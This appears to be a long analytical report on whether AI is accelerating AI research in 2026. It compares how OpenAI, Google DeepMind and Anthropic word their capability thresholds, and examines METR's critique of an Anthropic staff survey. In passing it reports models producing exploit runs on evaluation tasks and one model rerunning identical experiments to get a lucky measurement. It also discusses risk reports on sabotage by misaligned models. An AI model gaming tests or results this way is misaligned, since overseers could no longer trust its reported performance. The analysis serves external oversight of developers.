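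The acceleration in loss does not necessarily mean an equal acceleration in ability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news article, describes a METR note published on 5 December. According to the note, Epoch AI's Capabilities Index and a similar METR index show no matching break. METR's researchers suggest, only as a possible explanation, that models also differ in how well they use extra output, which can raise benchmark scores with little change in loss. If the indexes are right, METR was correct to place Sol near the existing trend, and the break in loss did not overturn the November verdict either.

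### Work without an answer key

The strongest objection to extrapolating is that METR's time horizons come mostly from tasks that a program can check. Companies can train models on such tasks by reinforcement learning because each attempt can be scored quickly. Someone who chooses a research direction may wait months to learn whether it was a good choice, and may never find out. Epoch AI found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that it might not carry over fully to other fields.

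The weak results that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 on designing evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments support the objection. But Newsroom America reports that METR now rates models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". No design was useful to METR's own staff, so the bar must require less than that.

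Two grades a year apart on a handful of tasks are not enough to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish. Evaluators can therefore extrapolate the ability they can easily test, but not the ability a system would need to run a research programme.

Naam makes a related objection with data from inside companies. According to Faisal, Naam puts the 80% horizon on real work at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. For a forecast, the size of the gap between these figures and extrapolations from METR's chart matters less than whether it is constant. If real work always lagged by a factor of 33, the figure Naam gives for OpenAI, a forecaster could add five doublings, or about 18 months at the faster rate, to each date. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October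 than the extrapolations predict, so the gap is widening and no fixed delay would correct for it.

This is weak evidence for a rate, because it covers only a few months and almost entirely leaves out Anthropic. Staff may also give a model harder jobs as it improves, which would hold down the measured horizon. There is little doubt that the gap exists, though, because OpenAI itself reports that its models do worse on work its employees assign than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite.

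METR relied on that gap in November 2025, when it treated its projected horizons as a rough upper limit on what models could do in real work. A year later, the gap still justifies a lower estimate of risk than the time horizons alone would support. But it is unsafe to assume the gap will last another six months, because models have improved at designing evaluations and nobody can yet measure how quickly. An evaluator whose six-month verdict relies on the gap could state in advance which result would cancel the verdict. One such result could be METR's staff choosing, for the first time, to use an evaluation that a model designed.

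## How can one score lead to different verdicts under differently worded thresholds?

A developer and an outside evaluator can agree on a model's time horizon, how to count its exploit runs and where the trend leads, and still disagree about whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. Test scores are in hours and percentages, but the thresholds in companies' safety policies describe things like replacing an engineer or doubling the pace of progress. Someone has to judge from the scores whether a threshold has been met, and the thresholds written by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic require quite different judgments.

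### The thresholds now in force

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for AI self-improvement, High and Critical. A model reaches High when its impact equals giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches Critical when it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI accepts as a sign of this either a "superhuman research-scientist agent" or a generational improvement (such as from OpenAI's o1 to o3) in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, at a pace the company can sustain for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024.

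At the High level, OpenAI must meet a stricter security standard, while at Critical it must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said this framework was still the foundation of its approach.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has two thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels, for machine-learning research. A model reaches the acceleration level when its use in AI development has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the automation level when it can fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI, at a roughly comparable total cost. "Any team" could mean every such team or just one, and models might be able to replace the easiest team years before the hardest.

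Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, sets a single threshold for automated research, which the company's models can meet in either of two ways. They pass a substitution test if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. They pass an acceleration test if Anthropic "observe[s] or expect[s]" AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and also at twice the fastest rate it sustained without such help, over at least three generations of models. For the acceleration test, it must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

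OpenAI's High level compares a model to an assistant for each researcher, Google's automation level to a team, and Anthropic's substitution test to an entire research staff. Google's acceleration level, Anthropic's acceleration test and one of OpenAI's signs of its Critical level instead measure the pace of progress. Google gives no figure for the speedup, while Anthropic requires the pace to double and OpenAI requires it to increase fivefold.

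### What counts as doubling

Anthropic explains its doubling with an example. Suppose that in a normal year a company triples its computing power and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, so its effective scale grows 9-fold. Fitting two such years of progress into one would mean 9 × 9, or 81-fold, growth. By the same arithmetic, OpenAI's fivefold pace would fit five years into one, for growth of about 59,000-fold. The comparison is rough because OpenAI doesn't define progress in these units, but it shows how far apart the two thresholds are.

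Doubling the rate of progress is also much harder than doubling researchers' productivity. In February 2026, Anthropic described its threshold as AI compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, and some readers thought this referred to researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it meant progress in AI capabilities overall.

The distinction between productivity and progress matters because research needs computing power as well as people. Suppose, for illustration, that progress depends equally on labour and computing power, so its rate rises with the square root of labour. If AI makes every researcher 1.5 times as productive, progress speeds up by a factor of only 1.22. Doubling the rate would take a fourfold gain in productivity, and OpenAI's fivefold pace would take a 25-fold gain. The equal split is an assumption, but a developer who reports productivity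 and an outsider who reports progress will publish different numbers under any split that gives computing power some weight.

In July, Anthropic narrowed the test again. Suppose a company can no longer get new computing power, and without AI its progress would slow to half the usual pace. If AI keeps progress at the usual pace, the company is moving twice as fast as it otherwise would, but Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed. It argues that the threshold should capture the start of runaway improvement, and that a steady trend may well continue if other factors keep slowing progress as much as AI speeds it up. An evaluator who wanted to know how much of the research AI was doing would reach the opposite conclusion from the same data.

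The verdict also depends on the baseline. By November 2026, METR's time horizons were doubling 1.9 times as fast as their long-run trend, 1.7 times as fast as Redwood Research had estimated for 2024, and 1.2 times as fast as it had estimated for 2025. These figures cover the whole industry on one kind of test, so they can't show whether Anthropic has met its own threshold. But Anthropic's baseline ends when AI began to contribute significantly to research, and someone has to choose that date. Choosing the end of 2025 instead of the end of 2024 would turn a pace close to the threshold into one well short of it.

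### Anthropic's early warning threshold

METR thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July 2026 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's policy does not use the phrase "early warning threshold" or include a lower threshold for automated research that the phrase could describe. Anthropic writes only that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds.

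METR's phrase therefore most likely refers to the acceleration test. The name fits because Anthropic designed that test to catch the onset of dramatic self-improvement, when researchers still have jobs and the company still has time to act. This reading would also explain how METR could think the threshold had plausibly been crossed but the risk of catastrophe was low. Those two views would be hard to reconcile under the substitution test, which describes a company that no longer needs its research staff. Anthropic used similar words in October 2024 about its first threshold for AI research, but there it meant an early sign that AI might automate research in other fields.

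### How Anthropic dropped the entry-level test

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, had no threshold for AI research. The nearest equivalent was a threshold for autonomous replication, which is close to what METR calls rogue replication. Anthropic tested for this with tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. The company added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025. A model reached the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and the upper level if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress.

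If a model reached the lower level, Anthropic had to write an affirmative case that identified the most pressing risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explained how the company had reduced them. On 10 February 2026 it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level. It added that confidently ruling the level out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of the policy, which did not include the entry-level test.

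The rewrite kept something close to the old upper level and removed the lower one. A model that can do everything a new research hire does, but has not doubled the pace of progress, would have crossed a threshold in early February and would not cross one now.

The burden of proof also appears to have moved. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could keep its existing safeguards only if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, which meant that unclear evidence counted against the company. Now Anthropic considers the research threshold met if it determines that a model satisfies one of the two tests, so unclear evidence leaves the model below the threshold.

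Anthropic kept some of the measures attached to the lower level. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 although it had concluded that the policy didn't require one. It now also publishes a risk report every three to six months, which must cover the danger from misaligned models whether or not a model has reached the research threshold. For readers who care mainly about that danger, the regular report may be more useful than a threshold that the company kept finding reasons not to apply.

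### How sure a company must be, and who decides

OpenAI's threshold requires a fivefold pace to be sustainable for several months, which guards against a false alarm from one lucky release but delays the verdict. If a generation takes four weeks at that pace, OpenAI would complete three in the first three months, before it had met the condition.

The forum post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* makes this complaint. It also objects that OpenAI certifies its own compliance and that nobody could measure the threshold, because OpenAI has not defined a generational improvement or said how many months "several" means. The superhuman researcher criterion is supposed to give earlier warning, but OpenAI has not published a test for it either.

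The post proposes that OpenAI halt when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months, with an independent body doing the evaluation. An independent body would settle who decides, but the threshold would still be hard to measure. Two working months are about 330 hours, eleven times the length of the longest tasks in METR's January suite. GPT-5.6 Sol would have been about 3 percent of the way to that threshold if exploit runs counted as failures, and at least 80 percent if they counted as successes.

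Anthropic's acceleration test requires less certainty, because the company need only expect the doubling and find it plausible that automation is a substantial cause. An outsider who found the same evidence suggestive but inconclusive could therefore conclude, without contradiction, that a model had met Anthropic's threshold but was far from OpenAI's Critical level.

OpenAI states no degree of certainty for its High level. It runs automated tests and sets an indicative threshold for each, which is a score chosen beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached the level. If the scores stay below these thresholds, the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, may conclude that the model is below High and recommend nothing further. But OpenAI also treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, so low scores can be enough for that conclusion without showing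 that the model's real ability is low.

OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on the group's recommendations, overseen by a board committee. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. Outside reviewers can publish their disagreement but can't change the verdict.

Anthropic must commission a full outside review if it has judged a model to be over the research threshold and has removed significant information from the public version of a report covering that model. An outsider can't trigger the review by concluding that a model is over the threshold. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, can request one at any time.

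### One body of evidence, seven tests

Suppose a company's newest model has a 50% time horizon of 12 hours and writes most of the company's code. Suppose also that the company's AI progress is 1.5 times as fast as its best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and that nobody disputes these figures. The table applies each company's threshold wording, including the entry-level test that Anthropic dropped, to the figures.

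| Threshold | What the model must match | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | A mid-career engineer assisting every researcher | Arguable, probably crossed |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman researcher, or a fivefold pace | Not crossed |
| Google, acceleration | A pace "substantially" above the past | Arguable |
| Google, automation | A whole research team | Not crossed |
| Anthropic, substitution | All research scientists and engineers | Not crossed |
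| Anthropic, acceleration | A doubled pace, observed or expected | Not crossed, unless the company expects a doubling |
| Anthropic, entry-level (until February 2026) | One junior researcher | Probably not crossed, but hard to rule out |

The model clearly doesn't meet the substitution test, Google's automation level or OpenAI's Critical level. A model that fails half of all 12-hour tasks can't take over from a team whose projects last months. At 1.5 times the usual pace, a model generation that took 20 weeks to develop would take about 13 weeks, and OpenAI's Critical level requires four.

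OpenAI's High level is the hardest to judge. The model writes most of the code, as a good engineer assisting a researcher would, but it fails more day-long assignments than that engineer would. If Claude Opus 4.6 is a guide, a model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds 80 percent of the time only on jobs of about an hour. But the model is much faster than a person, and a researcher can start ten copies at once and throw away the failures. A developer who expects a reliable colleague would say that the model falls short of the High level. An outsider who looks at the total effect on research would probably say that the model meets it, and the outsider's reading is stronger because OpenAI's wording is about impact.

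Whether a 50 percent speedup meets Google's acceleration level depends on whether it counts as "substantially" faster. In most industries it would, but an AI developer could argue that the pace of progress has always varied from year to year.

Under Anthropic's acceleration test, 1.5 is less than two, but the company must also look ahead. If its pace had risen from 1.2 to 1.5 in six months, the same rate of increase would bring it to two in another ten. The verdict would then be "no" if Anthropic looked one month ahead and "yes" if it looked a year ahead, and it has not specified how far ahead the expectation may reach.

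The entry-level test comes closest to a real case, because Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour horizon when Anthropic ruled that level out and admitted that ruling it out was getting harder. A model with that horizon would have passed more than half of the tasks in Anthropic's original autonomy tests, which were two to eight hours long.

Changing one figure at a time shows which evidence each wording depends on. If the horizon rises to 40 hours and the pace stays the same, the model becomes a much better candidate for the entry-level test and for High, but no verdict based on pace changes. If the pace rises to 2.1 and the horizon stays the same, the company meets Anthropic's acceleration test (if automation is a plausible cause) and can hardly deny that it meets Google's, but it is still far from Critical. Disputes about confidence intervals and exploit runs can therefore decide a verdict about replacing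 workers, but they matter much less to a verdict about pace, where the disputes are over baselines and causes.

### The High and Critical verdicts on GPT-5.6 Sol

In July 2026 OpenAI concluded that none of the three GPT-5.6 models, including Sol, reached the High threshold in AI self-improvement. METR wrote that it did not believe Sol would enable fully automated AI research or that it met the Critical threshold. Both thresholds come from the same framework, but METR gave no opinion on High.

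Critical is a higher level than High, so a model below Critical may still have reached High. METR could have published exactly the same conclusion if OpenAI had decided that Sol did reach High. METR's reason also doesn't show whether Sol reached High. It believed that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, but the best models of mid-2026 may already have been as useful as a mid-career engineer.

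In its summary of METR's finding, OpenAI reports only that METR judged Sol unable to enable fully automated AI research. OpenAI did not present this finding as support for its own verdict on High, but the summary comes at the end of the system card's section on self-improvement, where a hurried reader could easily take it as an endorsement of everything before it.

OpenAI's verdict on High therefore rests on its own tests. It used five sets:

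- finding 41 real bugs from the company's research experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours to days to fix
- writing fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware
- speeding up the training of a small language model
- improving a small open model after its initial training
- solving 72 machine-learning competition problems

Sol did better than GPT-5.5 on several of them. OpenAI was cautious because Sol solved only some of the hard bugs, because success with a small training run doesn't show that a model can design and operate one at full scale, and because the models often relied on a narrow set of strategies when improving the open model.

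These are good reasons to think that Sol could not run a research programme by itself, as the Critical threshold requires. They are weaker evidence about the High threshold, because an engineer who assists a researcher doesn't have to design full-scale training runs alone. The High threshold depends on how much more OpenAI's researchers get done than they did in 2024, which none of the five sets measures.

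OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, scored 78.05 percent on the debugging test, or 32 of the 41 bugs, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) places this below the indicative threshold for High. But many researchers would be delighted with an assistant who fixed three quarters of the bugs that take them hours or days to fix. OpenAI may have good reasons for a higher threshold, such as how long people spend checking the fixes, but the card doesn't explain the choice.

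### Do companies move the line as models approach it?

Critics object that developers rewrite their thresholds when models get close to them, and the dates lend this some support. In October 2024 Anthropic turned its threshold for autonomous replication into a checkpoint that only prompts further evaluation, because it had decided that the abilities it first had in mind didn't call for stronger safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI moved autonomous replication from its tracked categories to a list of research topics without thresholds. Anthropic removed the entry-level test two weeks after it reported trouble ruling it out. Anthropic's clarifications of April and July 2026 both chose the reading under which a company crosses the threshold later.

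Developers reply that the old tests had stopped measuring anything, which is often true of tests. When OpenAI replaced its self-improvement tests for GPT-5.6, it explained that one of the old ones was nearly saturated and that another contained problems nobody could solve under the test conditions. It didn't change the wording of its High and Critical thresholds. Replacing a saturated test is good practice, but a model's near-perfect score on the old test is still some evidence that it has the ability in question, and OpenAI should count that evidence in its next verdict.

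The reply is less convincing for Anthropic's February 2026 change, because Anthropic changed the threshold as well as the tests. The entry-level test was still meaningful, but its result had become uncertain, as one would expect when a model nears the threshold. Under the old policy, uncertainty was supposed to lead to stronger safeguards.

Anthropic's defenders also argue that the new threshold is closer to the real worry, because runaway acceleration might be dangerous, whereas an AI that can replace a junior researcher is not dangerous for that reason alone. The post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written in a personal capacity, also points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy. The company had warned that it might withdraw key commitments if its competitors did not make similar ones.

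Anthropic openly gave competition as one motive for the wider rewrite. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped this pledge, and that an executive saw little sense in unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Competition may be a sound reason to change a policy, but it has no bearing on whether a test still works.

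In September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical threshold in cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so, and released it with stronger safeguards. That decision was easier than one about AI research would be, because part of the cybersecurity threshold describes something a model can visibly do, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help. Astra built a working attack on a widely used browser in 29 hours and adapted it to the official release in another 12. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has described an equally recognisable event for AI research.

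A company that rewords a threshold could apply both the old and new wording to its latest model and publish the two verdicts side by side. METR did something similar in January 2026, when it replaced its task suite and published time horizons from both suites for the same models. If Anthropic had assessed each new model against the entry-level test after February, outsiders would know whether its models have since passed a threshold the company once considered important.

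## Why did METR accept Anthropic's February 2026 conclusion but not its evidence?

Anthropic dropped the entry-level test from its policy in February 2026, but the test was still central to the company's first risk report, published the same month. In the *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model, could not yet replace even an entry-level researcher and so was far from automating research as a whole. It concluded that the risk of a catastrophe through automated research was therefore "very low". In its review that spring, METR accepted that the model could not automate research but was not convinced that this was enough to make the risk low. METR also gave little weight to Anthropic's main evidence, a staff survey.

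### The tests that Opus 4.6 had outgrown

Anthropic's automated research tests could show that a model was not yet as good as a new hire, but a high score only meant that Anthropic had to look more closely. By February, Opus 4.6 was passing most of them. In the model's system card, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had made the training of a small language model 34 times faster, when a fourfold speedup was enough to pass. It scored 0.612 on a set of scaled-down research projects, where a score below 0.6 would have led Anthropic to conclude that it had not reached the entry-level threshold.

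Opus 4.6 still failed one of the hardest tests, writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language. It also solved slightly fewer than half of 45 difficult bug-fixing problems, but Anthropic used those to check for a lower level of ability. The company wrote that most of its automated tests no longer provided useful evidence for a rule-out, and that its case was "more tenuous than for any previous model".

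Another test suggested that Opus 4.6 had abilities its usual tools did not bring out. The model had to speed up a piece of low-level code, and Anthropic estimated that a 300-fold speedup would take a human expert about 40 hours. The model's best result was 190-fold with the standard scaffold and 427-fold with an experimental one. Any judgement about what Opus 4.6 could do after a few months of better tooling therefore had to allow for large improvements.

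### Sixteen employees

Anthropic asked 16 members of its technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffolding and tools. Earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users, whose work may be unusually easy to automate, so this time Anthropic included people from general research and from infrastructure and maintenance. It acknowledged that people who have used a model less are also less able to judge it.

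Eleven of the 16 said replacement was unlikely within three months. Three said it was likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted those five. Several had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with that view, for example that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to Anthropic, each of the five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection.

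Anthropic's system card gave both the original split and the final count, but its risk report gave only the final count, saying that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from correspondence with Anthropic that this was not quite true. One of the five had never directly said that the model fell short, and Anthropic had counted the person as a no because they were "clearly answering something different". METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) proposes the more accurate summary that, after the follow-up, fifteen participants put the chance below 50 percent and one did not directly answer.

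Anthropic hadn't decided beforehand how many yes answers would count against its conclusion. It expected a model over the threshold to get many of them, from most or all parts of the company. It might therefore have kept its conclusion with five yes answers out of 16, and it could have published and defended that count. Reporting "none" made the evidence look much stronger than the original answers did.

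### What the answers add up to

The lowest answer on offer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at one in a thousand and one who put it at 49 percent would both have chosen it. The survey's results therefore fit a wide range of average estimates, and the range also depends on which answers one counts. If "already possible" means certainty and "likely" means at least 50 percent, the lowest possible average for the original answers is (3 × 50 + 2 × 100) / 16, or about 22 percent. The other figures are calculated the same way.

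| Answers counted | Lowest possible average | Highest possible average |
|---|---|---|
| Original answers: 11 unlikely, 3 likely, 2 already possible | 22% | 66% |
| Anthropic's summary: 16 unlikely | 0% | just under 50% |
| METR's correction: 15 unlikely, 1 unknown | 0% | 53% |

The table shows that even Anthropic's summary is compatible with the 16 staff members having thought, on average, that there was close to a 50% chance the model could replace a researcher, though their average opinion is not the real chance.

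The answer "unlikely" is far too vague to support a verdict of "very low". If going without safeguards could do enough harm, even a 5 percent chance of needing them justifies adding them. An employee who put that chance at 10 percent would have had to answer "unlikely", and the report would have counted that answer as support for going without them. The blogger thezvi made the same complaint in *Claude Opus 4.6* when the system card came out, arguing that a 10 percent chance is already enough to require the stricter safeguards. METR suggested adding an answer such as "Very unlikely" for chances below 1 percent, or letting people enter any percentage. If all 16 respondents had chosen "below 1 percent", their average estimate could have been at most 1 percent, compared with about 50 percent under Anthropic's question.

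### How much each objection matters

METR graded each of its objections by how much it affected the report's main conclusion. A minor issue was very unlikely to change the conclusion, a significant issue cast meaningful doubt on a claim without affecting the conclusion, and a critical issue probably would affect it. METR found no critical issues. This table lists METR's grades for the problems with the survey, along with a rough estimate of how much each problem could change the result.

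| Problem | METR's grade | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest answer covers everything below 50% | Significant | Each "no" could mean any chance from 0 to 50% |
| Staff may judge AI's effect on their work badly | Significant | Unknown, in either direction |
| A missing answer counted as a "no" | Significant | 1 answer of 16 |
| Anthropic followed up only the worrying answers | Minor | Up to 5 answers of 16 |
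| The wording leaned towards "no" | Minor | Unknown, towards lower risk |
| Only 16 people answered | Minor | Up to 17% of all staff might say "yes" |

The 17 percent figure means that if that share of all technical staff would answer yes, a random sample of 16 would still contain no yes answers about one time in 20. Anthropic didn't choose its sample at random, so the real uncertainty is larger. A bigger sample would not have helped much with the main problem, because even if a thousand employees all chose "unlikely," the chance could still be anywhere between 0 and 50 percent.

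METR probably should have rated the issue with the follow-up as more serious. The follow-up changed the count more than anything else did, from five yes answers to none. METR worried that employees might feel more pressure to give reassuring answers in a conversation than in a survey, and thezvi suspected that the five had learned how important it was not to say yes. METR rated the issue as minor because it had no reason to think Anthropic had applied strong pressure, although it saw only summaries of the conversations.

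Following up only with people who answered yes biases the result, even if nobody is pressured. Suppose one respondent in five misunderstood the question, whichever way they answered. Anthropic would have found the one mistaken yes among its five, but missed about two mistaken noes among the other eleven. Some of the eleven may also have given inconsistent answers, such as reporting a huge gain in their own productivity while calling replacement unlikely. Estimates of that gain ranged from 30 to 700 percent. Contacting everyone, or a random few from each group, would have avoided the problem.

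METR based its objection to the wording on the questionnaire itself, which Anthropic shared privately. The title named ASL-4, the stricter level of safeguards that would apply if the model crossed the threshold, and the opening line described the survey as one of the main inputs to that decision. The key question was in a table of abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Staff therefore knew which answer Anthropic expected and which one would be inconvenient for it. The AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom thezvi quotes, didn't expect Opus 4.6 to be dangerous but saw clear potential for groupthink and social pressure in the survey.

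The objection about calibration is harder to weigh. METR's earlier experiments had shown that developers overestimate how much AI helps them. In a May 2026 survey on AI use at work, METR (2026) found that its own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, and suggested that they might have had those experiments in mind. If Anthropic's employees also overestimated how much AI helped them, they probably overrated the model, which would make their "no" answers more convincing. But METR was most doubtful that people can judge the limits of what a model they have barely used could do with better tools. The jump from 190-fold to 427-fold on the coding test shows that such a guess could be far too low.

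### Faster research without full automation

METR's other main objection would apply even if the survey had been perfect. The first step of Anthropic's argument is sound, because a model that can't do an entry-level researcher's whole job can't do everyone's. But the danger Anthropic described was rapid progress, and a model can cause that without fully replacing anyone. METR gives the example of AI systems that do all the engineering, run all the experiments and analyse the results, which could make progress much faster even while people still choose the direction of the research.

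Suppose researchers spend 80 percent of their time running experiments and 20 percent deciding what to try. If AI makes running experiments ten times as fast, a 100-day project takes 28 days, so the researchers work about 3.6 times as fast. The model may still be useless at deciding what to try, in which case it would fail the entry-level test.

Overall AI progress would speed up less than the staff's work. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a rough formula. It raises the staff's speedup to the power of 0.55 to get the speedup of research, then assumes research accounts for two thirds of AI progress and larger training runs, which don't speed up, account for the rest. A 3.6-fold speedup of the staff roughly doubles the pace of research and makes overall progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is most of the way to the doubling that Anthropic's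 policy treats as dramatic acceleration. Redwood Research considers exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and using a different one would change the result a good deal.

Anthropic's own wording left it open to this objection. In the same risk report, it recommended that the whole industry take precautions against models that could "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams, and judged that its own models did neither. But its argument covered only full automation, and the report's only evidence on acceleration came from charts of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Anthropic estimated that progress had been relatively steady over the previous year or so, but had low confidence in this and described the work as early-stage.

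Anthropic also treated the automation of AI research as an early sign of automation in other fields, such as weapons development, on the assumption that AI research would come first. METR thought this assumption was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it, ideally with evidence comparing the fields.

METR agreed with four of the five claims it picked out from the report, including that Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate research and that the risk was very low. It marked itself "uncertain" only about the claim linking those two, that falling short of full automation is enough to make the risk low.

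### Why METR agreed about the risk

METR reached the same conclusion largely from other evidence. It had its own test results for Opus 4.6, including the model's time horizon and early results from a software benchmark called MirrorCode. By May, the public had also been using the model for about three months, and METR knew of no credible report that it had substantially automated any dangerous field of research. Anthropic's survey had asked employees about a three-month period, so most of the period they were forecasting had passed by then.

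The public record is stronger evidence than the time horizon, whose interval was too wide to rule out much by itself. Many companies and universities had access to the model, their own tools, and good reason to publicize an automated laboratory, but none had done so. This is weaker evidence about Anthropic itself, which had a better scaffold for at least one task and might not announce such a success.

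Anthropic also gave METR better evidence in private than it had put in the report, including analysis of how staff used the model and examples of its mistakes. METR found that this made the risk look lower, though not low enough without the outside evidence. Anthropic did publish some similar evidence in the system card, where it mentioned that Opus 4.6 had failed a significant number of real research tasks that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. A list of those tasks would have been more persuasive than the survey as evidence that the model can't fully replace such a researcher, because readers could have checked whether a new hire would have managed them.

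METR would probably have disagreed with the verdict if it had only had the report. It says it would have asked Anthropic for much more information and graded some of the issues as critical if the answers weren't good enough. Because METR graded issues by their effect on the conclusion, and was already confident of the conclusion for other reasons, it could not grade even very weak evidence as critical. The issues it graded "significant" were gaps in the report that its other reasons for confidence made up for.

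Nobody had that outside evidence in February, when Anthropic published its conclusion, and it can't exist for a model that a company uses only internally. METR's review did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, the stronger model that Anthropic had by then released only to selected organisations. An outsider reviewing such a model would have to rely much more on the developer's evidence.

### What Anthropic changed

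METR sent Anthropic two versions of its review in late April. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but removed nothing from either version. The second version took account of two corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. One was to state that a respondent had never directly answered the main question. The other was to describe the tooling improvements as "modest", because without that word the survey's result seemed to cover larger improvements than the staff had considered. METR advised readers to use the first version, which assessed Anthropic's report as originally published.

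Neither correction changed the reasoning, so METR's objections to the range of answers, the neglect of acceleration and the use of AI research as an early sign remained in the second version. In August, Anthropic raised one of its February ratings from "very low" to "low", but it did so because it had overlooked the platforms where contractors give feedback to its models, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports.

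Anthropic had begun to treat surveys differently before METR's review came out. In the April system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a survey of 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50 percent chance of doing so within three months. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with the respondents, as they had in February, but this time it didn't hold those discussions. METR had sent Anthropic a draft list of its objections in March, but Anthropic did not give that as a reason for the change.

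The two surveys' results are more alike than Anthropic's summaries suggest. Before any follow-up, 5 of 16 people thought that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher or probably would soon. For Mythos Preview, 5 of 18 gave it at least an even chance. Mythos Preview is clearly the stronger model, so either the staff had become stricter about what replacement means or the surveys were too small to detect the difference.

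Anthropic based its April verdict mainly on daily experience with Mythos Preview. Its Responsible Scaling Officer judged that the model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones, and the company admitted that it was hard to show outsiders the basis for this judgment. It published examples of the model's failures to help. In one, Mythos Preview ran about 160 further experiments, most with identical code, to get a lucky measurement. Readers can judge these examples, but Anthropic selected them, and they can't show how often the model fails.

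Anthropic also addressed the possibility that METR had found missing in February. It considered dramatic acceleration unlikely without a model that could replace many senior researchers, because so much talent and computing power already goes into improving AI. The alternative was a model with extreme skill in a few core areas of research, which Anthropic expected its staff to notice easily. METR had asked for this kind of argument, but it depends on staff noticing such a model, and METR had just questioned their judgment of such things.

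Redwood Research was unhappy that Anthropic had published a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview with almost no detail about the survey behind it. It wanted to know the exact question and how long people had spent on it, and would have preferred that a third party run the survey. It also cared less about a representative sample than about respondents who had thought carefully about what a speedup means. That conflicts somewhat with METR's request for more respondents, since adding casual users wouldn't make the sample better informed. Redwood Research guessed, with low confidence, that AI made Anthropic's staff about 1.55 times as fast.

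Anthropic has since become more sceptical of such answers too. The Decoder reports that in a March survey of 130 employees, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview had increased their output fourfold. Anthropic thinks the true figure is somewhat lower, and cites METR's finding that developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

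## How did Anthropic and METR read the same data on the speed of AI research in 2026?

Surveys ask staff to judge their own work, which people often do badly. Anthropic could also measure how fast the test scores of successive Claude models were rising, which depends less on opinion. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In November METR, after eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data, judged that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Their best estimates were nearly the same, and they differed mostly over how to describe a number slightly below 2 with large uncertainty on either side.

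### From August to November

Anthropic's risk report, published on August 14, covered an unreleased model called Model 2, which appeared to be more powerful than the company's best Mythos model, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's production systems. The company said AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

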